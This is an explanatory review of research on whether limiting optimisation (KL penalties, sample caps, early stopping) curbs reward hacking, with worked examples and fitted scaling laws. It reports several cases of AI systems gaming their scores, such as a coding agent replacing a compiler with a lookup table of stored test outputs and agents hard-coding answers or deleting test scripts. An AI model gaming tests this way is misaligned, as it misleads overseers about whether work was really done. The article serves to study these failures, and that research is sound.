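# Does Limiting Optimisation Power Reduce Reward Hacking? The Empirical Evidence

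## What does it mean to limit optimisation, and how is the effect on reward hacking measured?

Developers train and steer AI systems with scores. A chatbot's score may come from a model that predicts which answers people like, and a coding agent's is often the share of automated tests that its program passes. The score stands in for something harder to measure, and a system can often raise it without doing what the developers wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers can respond by improving the score, or they can keep the flawed score and limit the optimisation by training the system less, choosing from fewer of its attempts, or capping how far it may drift from its starting behaviour. Whether such limits work depends a good deal on how researchers define and measure hacking.

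*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a written specification of a C compiler and a set of visible tests, and kept further tests hidden. OpenAI's Codex wrote the code, and a search program called AIDE chose which version to develop further, based only on the visible tests. One version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version compiled nothing and instead looked up each input in a 2,900-line table of stored outputs, which Codex had made by running the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler. This version passed none of the hidden tests, but AIDE kept it because it passed 97% of the visible ones.

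### Proxy reward and true reward

The *proxy reward* is the score that the process optimises, which here was the share of visible tests passed. The *true reward* is how well the system does what its designers want, in this case compile C programs in general. Designers can rarely measure true reward during optimisation, so they use a proxy. The *proxy–true gap* is the difference between measured proxy performance and independently measured true performance.

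*Reward hacking* means gaining proxy reward in ways that do not increase the true reward, or that reduce it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists "specification gaming" and "reward gaming" among its near-synonyms. *Overoptimisation* is a narrower term for the stage at which true reward falls as proxy reward continues to rise.

Definitions of reward hacking differ in how bad the outcome must be. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) counts a result as reward hacking only if true reward drops below what the system achieved before optimisation. The proxy must also have correlated with true reward in ordinary behaviour. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. Optimising average speed produced autonomous cars that blocked the on-ramps, so highway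 traffic flowed freely but the cars on the ramp never arrived.

### How a proxy gets optimised

A *policy* is a system's rule for choosing outputs or actions, expressed as probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the system produces outputs, a scorer rates them, and the training algorithm changes the policy by adjusting the system's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scorer is a *reward model*. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train the reward model to predict which answer people prefer. For mathematics and code, the scorer is often a program that checks answers or runs tests.

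*Best-of-n* needs no training. It draws n outputs from a fixed model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward.

Both methods move a system away from its *reference policy*, the policy before optimisation. The usual measure of that movement is the *KL divergence*, in units called nats:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Here π₀(y) is the probability of output y under the reference policy, and π(y) is its probability after optimisation. Developers commonly train a model to maximise its expected proxy reward minus β times this divergence, so a larger β penalises moving away from the reference policy more heavily.

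A three-output example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) is small enough to work through. The reference policy produces a good answer (true quality 0.9, proxy reward 0.62) 49% of the time and a mediocre one (0.6 and 0.48) another 49%. The remaining 2% goes to a bad answer, with true quality 0.4, to which the proxy wrongly gives its top score of 0.64. Across ordinary outputs the proxy looks excellent; its correlation with true quality is about 0.88. Best-of-n then gives these averages:

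| Samples (n) | Proxy reward | True reward | Chance of the bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 87% |

True reward rises up to four samples because selection filters out the mediocre answer. It then falls because larger batches are more likely to contain the rare bad answer, which is selected whenever it appears. Overoptimisation starts at the fifth sample, but hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it starts only at the nineteenth, where true reward drops below its starting level. A cap of four samples would be ideal, but nobody could have chosen that number from the proxy column.

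The same example shows the appeal of a KL penalty. A policy that always gives the good answer diverges from the reference policy by 0.7 nats, while one that always gives the bad answer diverges by 3.9 nats, because the reference policy rarely produced that answer.

Comparing action probabilities can be misleading for systems that act over many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a simulated insulin controller that gives only slightly less insulin at each moment than its reference policy, yet leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, captures this difference.

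### Why not find a proxy that cannot be hacked?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if it never ranks one policy above another when the true reward ranks them the other way round. They show that, across all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy just as the true reward does or gives every policy the same score. The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two such sums have different weights, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other, and a continuous range of policies always includes that change. The result still holds when only policies that already score near the maximum are considered.

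Restricting an agent to a finite set of policies, at least two of which behave differently, guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that either cleans or skips each of three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, but a reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

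Skalse and colleagues concluded that designers must restrict the possible policies or control the optimisation, unless they give up optimising rewards. This is the main theoretical argument for limits, but it does not show which limit to use. The theorem proves that there is a pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. It does not prove that training will reach them, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Even if an unhackable proxy exists for a small set of policies, the developer's actual proxy may still be hackable. Laidlaw and colleagues consider the definition too strict for practical use, so they based theirs on correlation under a reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on their version.

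### What can be limited

| Limit | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Movement away from the reference policy | A KL penalty |
| Samples | Candidates the scorer chooses among | Best-of-4 instead of best-of-100 |
| Sharpness of selection | How strongly the choice favours the top score | A *quantiliser*, which picks at random from the top fraction q of reference actions |
| Training | Updates made against the proxy | Stopping early |
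| Model size | What the system can work out | A smaller network |
| Actions and tools | What the system can do to its surroundings | No write access to the test files |
| Planning horizon | How far ahead rewards count | Rewarding each step on its own |
| Search steps | Rounds of revising and retesting | A fixed budget of attempts |

Caps on distance, samples, sharpness, training or search steps limit how strongly the process optimises the proxy. Exploits remain possible but occur less often. A smaller model or a shorter list of tools limits what the system can do, which rules out some exploits along with some legitimate solutions. A shorter planning horizon has some of both effects.

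Repairing the proxy differs from limiting optimisation because it changes the target. Wang and colleagues distinguish the information lost when a rich goal is reduced to a single score from the amplification of the resulting errors by optimisation. Repair addresses the loss, and limits address the amplification. Repair does not always help. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 to 9 percentage points on a database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. If an experiment changes both the tests and the step budget, its results cannot show which change caused the effect.

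The meaning of a limit also depends on where the optimisation happens. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares optimising a model's weights, the selection among its outputs, and its prompt. Training the weights can make behaviour common that the original model almost never showed, and the trained weights are hard to read. Selection returns only outputs that the original model produced, and with n samples the divergence from that model is at most ln n − (n−1)/n nats, or roughly 6 nats for a thousand samples. A prompt can be read directly, but capping its length or the number of edits does not usefully bound behaviour, because one line can change a great deal. In a production system Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised a judge model's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the system's precision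 at identifying defects did not change.

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) optimised prompts automatically and found that those causing frequent hacking usually contained explicit instructions for the hack. Deleting these instructions reduced the hacking.

How much reward hacking to expect depends on which outputs the proxy misjudges, as well as on distance from the reference policy. Wahi gives an example with five possible outputs and a true reward of 0.31 before optimisation. When the proxy's errors are on rare outputs, unrestricted selection raises true reward to about 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10, while a tightly bounded, prompt-like adjustment ends at 0.60. When the error is on an output that was already common, the same bounded adjustment lowers true reward to 0.04. Limiting distance therefore protects against errors on outputs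 the reference policy rarely produces, but does much less against errors on outputs it already produces often.

### Measuring the damage

Since true reward is out of reach, every experiment needs a substitute for it, and each substitute has blind spots.

The most controlled measure uses a *gold reward model*, a large reward model that stands in for the true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used one with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and tracked both scores while optimising against the proxies. This gives exact curves at low cost. The method doesn't measure any difference between the gold model and what people want, and the two models may share errors that don't appear as a gap between their scores. Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could also hack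 their gold model, so they declined to train a chatbot directly on it.

In robotics, an accurate simulator can play the same role. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, added known errors to the simulator that scored a robot's candidate actions, then rescored the chosen actions in the simulator without those errors. They also recorded whether the robot finished its task safely. This check is useful because both simulators apply the same short-range scoring rule.

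For code, the common substitute is a set of held-out tests, and hacking is measured as the drop from visible to hidden test scores. But incompetence produces the same drop. On the database task, agents often wrote a separate handler for each query feature. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its handlers could not work together. Zhao and colleagues count this 65-point gap as moderate reward hacking, though they grant that the agent was not deliberately gaming anything. By their classification, deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. This problem matters most when a study limits capability, because a weaker model writes worse programs and its gap can widen without any exploits.

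Hidden tests can misclassify both honest and shortcut solutions. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found honest solutions that failed one hidden test because they missed an edge case or ran too slowly. They also found three shortcut solutions by Claude Code that passed every visible and hidden test. Some attempts to hard-code answers failed even the visible tests, so a study that examines only high-scoring programs would miss them.

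The remaining approach is to log what an agent does and have people or language models check the record for exploits. This comes closest to measuring hacking in the ordinary sense, but its accuracy depends on the reader. Biddulph and Carroll's judge models agreed with human labels 88% of the time, compared with 93% agreement between the two humans. Gabor and colleagues' best judges made no errors on clear-cut problems, but the study's 308 submissions contained only 12 confirmed cases of hacking, and nobody reviewed all the unflagged submissions. Simple alarms can also give false positives. For example, Gemini deleted the test script in six runs, but its solution was correct in all six.

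The hacking rate also depends on which runs are counted. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, a Kimi model hacked in 20.8% of all runs but in 46.8% of those classed as engaged. A limit that makes an agent do less could lower the rate across all runs by reducing the number that count as engaged.

### Four possible results of a limit

A limit on optimisation gives an *improved trade-off* if the system reaches more true reward at the same level of optimisation or of proxy reward. It causes a *delay* if the relationship between proxy and true reward stays the same and the system moves along it more slowly or not as far. A delay can still be useful if someone knows when to stop. The limit may also have *no effect* on hacking. Khattar and colleagues pointed out that discarding every action the scorer predicts to be unsafe would not remove the worst cases,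 which were unsafe actions that the scorer predicted to be safe.

Finally, a limit can do *harm*, usually by blocking real improvements along with the exploits. In the same robot experiments, going from 5 candidate actions to 75 cut the completion rate on one handover task from 50% to 10%, so a cap would have helped there, though each setting had only ten episodes. But over all 60 tasks with faulty scorers, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, so capping every task at one candidate would have made the robot slightly worse on average.

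To distinguish a limit that improves the trade-off from one that only delays reward hacking, researchers need to measure true reward at many points during runs with and without the limit. If the limited run's points fall on the unlimited run's curve, the limit has only delayed reward hacking, and stopping early would have achieved the same result. If they lie above the curve, the trade-off has improved. Comparing endpoints is not enough, because a run that stops near its peak will beat one that continued past it, whatever caused it to stop.

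The choice of horizontal axis can also change the conclusion. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimisation, so KL divergence is a fair measure of optimisation only within one method. Even within reinforcement learning, the axis matters. Their runs with a KL penalty reached the same gold score at a given divergence as the runs without it, which suggests that the penalty delays reward hacking. But the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward at that divergence, so their gold score is lower when the runs are compared at equal proxy reward.

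## How does true reward change as a reward model is optimised harder?

When a system optimises a reward model harder, true reward usually rises, flattens and then falls, while proxy reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues measured this curve closely enough to fit formulas to it, and much of the later work on limiting optimisation builds on their result.

Gao and colleagues copied the set-up of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. The policy was usually a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model first trained to imitate human-written answers. The 6-billion-parameter gold reward model scored 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. The researchers kept 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies with best-of-n,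 up to n = 60,000, and with reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty.

The smooth curves are averages over many questions, and scores on single questions are more erratic. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten samples, the answer that a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred, the top answer was a confused one about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge, so some of the gold model's scores are odd too.

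### The two fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let R(d) be the gain in gold reward over that policy. Gao and colleagues fitted these two laws:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α determines how fast gold reward rises at first, and β determines how strongly the curve bends back down. Both are fitted to the data. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty weight, which is also usually written β.

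The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β) with a gain of α²/(4β). The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL divergence, since KL is d squared. The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β − β ln d, so it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Its gain returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is e times the distance of the peak and about 7.4 times its KL. Overoptimisation begins at the peak, but hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it begins only where the gain returns to zero.

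Here is a best-of-n case with α = 1 and β = 0.25. These coefficients are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The curve is very flat near its peak, so a developer who capped n anywhere between 10 and 1,000 would lose at most 17% of the best possible gain. With coefficients like these, best-of-n could lose some of the improvement but would never leave the system worse than it started, because that would take 24 million answers to a question and nobody draws that many.

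The formulas also give the cost of setting a budget wrongly, whatever the coefficients are:

| KL spent, relative to the peak | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

If the laws are right, stopping short of the peak by some factor loses less true reward than overshooting it by the same factor. This is a reasonable argument for a cautious cap on optimisation when nobody knows where the peak is.

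The best-of-n formula has stronger support than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, then ran the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and it predicted the new results well. They did not test the reinforcement learning formula in this way, and it cannot hold for very small d because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. They tried a version without that defect, but it extrapolated much worse. They also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which are the only scores a developer normally sees.

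Converting n to nats can also overstate the divergence for best-of-n. Gao and colleagues treated the formula ln n − (n−1)/n as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is an upper limit and that the real value can be far lower. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, for example, the real divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without end as n increases. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice among its n samples, which is usually true of long free-form answers but not of one-word or multiple-choice answers. For those short answers, a limit of 147 samples, which the formula converts to 4 nats, may be quite different from a real limit of 4 nats.

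### What moves the peak

Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before true reward fell. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all sizes and let only β shrink as the proxy grew. In that law the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so modest improvements in the reward model can move it a long way. If α/β rose from 2 to 3, for instance, the peak would move from about 7 nats to about 55. (Those ratios are invented too.)

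More comparison data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, but less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Training for one pass over four times as many comparisons improved gold scores substantially, but training for four passes over the same comparisons left them unchanged. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, however they had reached that error, but found only weak evidence for this.

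Policy size made little difference to overoptimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to overoptimise sooner. They compared only two sizes, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

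A developer can also replace the reward model during training with one trained on fresh comparisons. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model at each stage and the same coefficients throughout. Each stage then contributes (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and the total exceeds the single-stage gain by βd ln k. This bonus grows without limit as k increases, though Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the stages became too short. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), however, reports that overoptimisation shrank with each new reward model but that the improvement levelled off after about three rounds. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updates brought a proxy back into line with an expert model's scores, but reinforcement learning overoptimised it again within 200 steps in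 every round. That proxy had learned only from numerical scores, and one that also learned from the expert model's written feedback was significantly more robust.

### Newer kinds of scorer

Many reward models now judge in words or work through a checklist, but true reward still rises and then falls as they are optimised harder. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training against rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an answer should meet. In a medical run, the gold score on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the proxy score kept climbing to 72%. In a science run, the gold score fell 22 percentage points from its peak.

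*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used language models to judge short stories. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, labelled story pairs to train proxy judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The proxy judges then chose between pairs of new stories during a policy's training. Some judges gave a verdict directly, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

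Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy it was training. Accuracy on a fixed test set was a poorer predictor of policy quality. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the direct judges did at every size, but the direct judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Among successive versions of one reasoning judge, an earlier version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. Held-out accuracy measures the judge's errors on ordinary outputs, but optimisation pushes the policy towards errors on other kinds of output.

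Policy size mattered more in Raychev and colleagues' experiments than in Gao and colleagues'. Under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best gold rating at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320. The two smallest policies were still near their best when the recorded runs ended, around step 460. Raychev and colleagues counted training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues measured KL divergence, so the findings don't strictly conflict. Still, a step limit that suits a small model may be far too high for a larger one.

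The gold ratings in this study may not be fully reliable. In one pairing of policy and judge, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated point in training had the same opening line. When a different, much larger judge compared policies from the two kinds of training, those trained by direct judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons. The gold score may peak after the point at which a human reader would have stopped training.

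### Why nats are not comparable across methods

Reinforcement learning needs more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, and Gao and colleagues found that it also reaches a higher divergence before it overoptimises. The divergence of best-of-n grows only logarithmically with n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

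A model can change its phrasing in ways that add to the divergence without affecting either score. A well-aimed change can also alter behaviour considerably while adding little divergence. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in its summarisation experiments, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before true reward began to fall, and that best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to move that far.

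The two methods look much more similar when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, but reinforcement learning still showed a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first and later reached a higher gold peak. A developer who tunes a KL limit on one method therefore learns little about the right limit for another.

### Noise alone does not make true reward fall

Reward models are noisy, and hard selection picks out the noise. This is a common explanation of the curve, and it explains why gains in true reward are disappointing, but ordinary noise cannot explain why true reward falls.

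Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, and that both follow normal distributions. Among outputs with proxy reward x, the average true reward is then

E[X | X + Z = x] = E[X] + (x − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction at the end is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from real differences in quality. If quality and noise have equal variance, the fraction is one half, and an output that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is on average 2 points above average in true quality. If the noise variance is nine times the quality variance, the same output is on average only 0.4 points above. The fraction never becomes negative, however noisy the proxy is, so selecting for a higher proxy score always raises expected true reward. Researchers call the shortfall in true quality regressional Goodhart, a version of Goodhart's law, the adage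 that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true reward to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation reaches outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. On this reading, regressional Goodhart explains why gold reward initially rises more slowly than proxy reward, and extremal Goodhart accounts for the β term that bends the curve down. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* shows that even independent noise can let the proxy rise without limit while true reward stays where it began, if the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are relatively common.

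The type of error therefore matters more than its size. Wahi points out that a proxy that overrates every output by the same amount is harmless under best-of-n, because it ranks outputs exactly as the true reward does.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which true reward has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger. Under these conditions, true reward can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the last case, a cap on samples could do real damage by stopping selection near the lowest point.

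### Methods without a separate reward model

Several popular training methods do not use a reward model. One of them, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers that people have already compared to adjust the policy, so that it favours the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than the reference policy does. No scorer evaluates the policy's new outputs during training, so one might expect the policy to have nothing to exploit.

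In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) still found the same pattern with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For all three, win rates against the dataset's summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its reference. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven strengths of KL constraint for each method. Runs with loose constraints often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, and further training made them worse.

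Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning law fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't settle which formula describes it.

The explanation is that the training objective depends only on the relative probabilities of answers that appear in the comparisons. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, equally likely at the start, and one person prefers the first to the second while another prefers the second to the first. Any policy that gives those two equal probability minimises the DPO loss. One such policy chooses each half the time, and another puts nearly all its probability on the third answer, which nobody has judged. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a toy problem with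 a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

Smaller models did worse. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest under the same constraints and overoptimised almost immediately, whereas the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This looks like the reverse of what Raychev and colleagues found, but in DPO the policy is also its own reward model, so a larger network improves both the reward model and the optimiser.

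Within each model size, neither the training loss nor how accurately the policy ranked preferred answers above rejected ones was clearly related to the win rate. A developer who wants to stop at the peak therefore has to measure quality separately, several times within the first pass. Penalising length, which policies are known to exploit, changed the curve but did not remove the overoptimisation.

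### How much optimisation can the data support?

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean scaling law for the amount of comparison data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, along with a rule for how a KL budget should grow with the amount of data.

Their model is deliberately simple. There is a large pool of possible answers, and the true reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant. People have compared M pairs of answers, which they chose without knowing the rewards. The starting policy picks among relevant answers without regard to quality, and the optimised policy may use the comparisons but may move at most K nats away. Its average gain in true reward then obeys

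gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

The terms in the minimum are proved separately. The proof of the budget term uses the fact that the average of any quantity f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Let f be t times the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds the mean, for some positive number t. With normally distributed rewards, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives a gain of at most K/t + tσ²/2, which is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve also initially rises in proportion to the square root of the divergence.

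The data term comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Nothing in the data distinguishes the remaining answers from average ones. So even a perfect learner can do no better than pick the best of roughly 2pM draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected maximum of N such draws grows only like σ√(2 ln N).

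Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this ceiling. Their policy uses about √(2M) answers and compares every pair, which reveals their complete ranking. For each prompt, it draws about e^K of the relevant answers at random and returns the highest-ranked. This stays within the budget, and for large K and M its gain approaches the same formula with ln(p√(2M)) in place of the data term. This gain and the ceiling differ by a factor of at most about √2. The law keeps the same form when labels are noisy, because an answer's share of wins still recovers the ranking when there are enough comparisons.

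Because of the logarithm, it takes much more data to make a little more room for optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons support at most 2.3 more nats, or about half that under the constructed policy. For best-of-n, ten times the data therefore justifies at most about ten times the samples. The ceiling on the gain rises even more slowly. With p set to 1 for simplicity, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

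The theorem, however, predicts that true reward levels off rather than falls. The proxy in its construction is the best possible estimate of each answer's reward given the data, so the average true reward always equals the average proxy reward. Real reward models are not ideal estimators, so this equality may not hold for them. The theorem itself shows only that any budget beyond the data's limit is wasted, so Aouad and colleagues' warning that the extra budget risks overoptimisation rests on experiments like Gao and colleagues'.

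For their own experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 samples per prompt and recorded the highest average gold gain that each proxy reached. They repeated the test with a softer selection rule that reweights answers according to their proxy scores. In some runs they also added realistic noise, which flipped about a third of the labels.

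The table gives the share of variation in peak gain (R²) that four candidate laws explain in some of these settings.

| Proxy and labels | Selection | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, clean | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, clean | Softer selection | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

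Growth in proportion to M or √M is clearly wrong. The choice between ln M and √(ln M) is much closer. The difference was not statistically significant for the smallest proxy, and ln M fitted slightly better with noisy labels. With clean labels, √(ln M) fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies. The gold scores were not normally distributed for the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, so the law seems to tolerate some departure from its assumptions.

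These fits test how high the peak is, but not whether the best KL budget, where the peak lies, grows with ln M. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold scores, which a developer cannot do. They added data by adding prompts, with 300 pairs each, so the effect of more comparisons can't be separated from the effect of covering more topics. They trained no policy and used no human labels.

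Even if the rule holds, it gives the budget's rate of growth but not its starting point, because nobody knows p for a real system. A developer would still have to find the peak once, with human ratings or another independent measure of quality, before using the rule to decide how far to raise the budget when more comparisons arrive.

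## Does a KL penalty prevent reward hacking or only slow it?

A KL penalty is the usual limit on optimisation when developers train language models with reinforcement learning. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations that learn from human preferences still used one as of 2026. Evidence on its effectiveness is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' tests it worked no better than stopping training early, while in some later experiments it prevented collapses that occurred without it.

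### What the coefficient does

With a penalty, training maximises

E[R̃(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where R̃ is the proxy reward, π the current policy and π₀ the reference policy. Developers choose β, and some adjust it during training to hold the divergence near a target. If training found the best possible policy for this objective, that policy would be

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R̃(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses this formula to compare any two outputs a and b:

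π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) · exp( (R̃(a) − R̃(b)) / β )

If one output's proxy reward exceeds another's by β, its probability relative to the other is therefore multiplied by about 2.7. When the reference policy gives two outputs equal probability, the proxy alone determines which becomes more likely, so if it ranks them wrongly, the worse output becomes more likely despite the penalty.

The three-answer example from the first section shows the effect of β. In that example, the proxy scores a rare bad answer slightly above a common good one.

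| β | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of the bad answer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 2% | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.04 | 0.55 | 6% | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 69% | 0.55 |

With β near 0.04, the penalised policy does better than best-of-n at any point in this example. But at every value of β, the formula raises the probability of the bad answer, because that answer has the highest proxy reward. The penalty only limits the increase. Finding the best β also requires the last column, which a developer cannot normally see.

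### The case that a penalty only slows hacking

In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty only delayed overoptimisation. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several penalty strengths. Stronger penalties made the gold score level off sooner but did not change the score reached at a given KL divergence, so each penalised run ended at a point that the unpenalised run had already passed.

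The penalised runs also had a wider gap between proxy and true reward. This is probably because the penalty discourages changes that earn no proxy reward, so the policy gains more proxy reward for each nat it moves. In this experiment, the extra proxy reward did not raise the gold score.

Gao and colleagues warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training. Their runs without a KL penalty were also restrained, because they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that discourages each update from moving far from the most recent version of the policy. This also slows the drift from the starting policy, and it seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty did, for reasons Gao and colleagues could not explain. Their test therefore measured the effect of adding an explicit KL penalty to the restraint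 already in PPO.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports a much larger benefit. With an ordinary reward model, PPO produced a far better policy with a KL penalty than without one. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' result because it compares only final policies. The penalty became unnecessary once the researchers had fine-tuned the reward model to be pessimistic, so that it no longer overrated unfamiliar answers.

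### Why a small divergence can hide a large error

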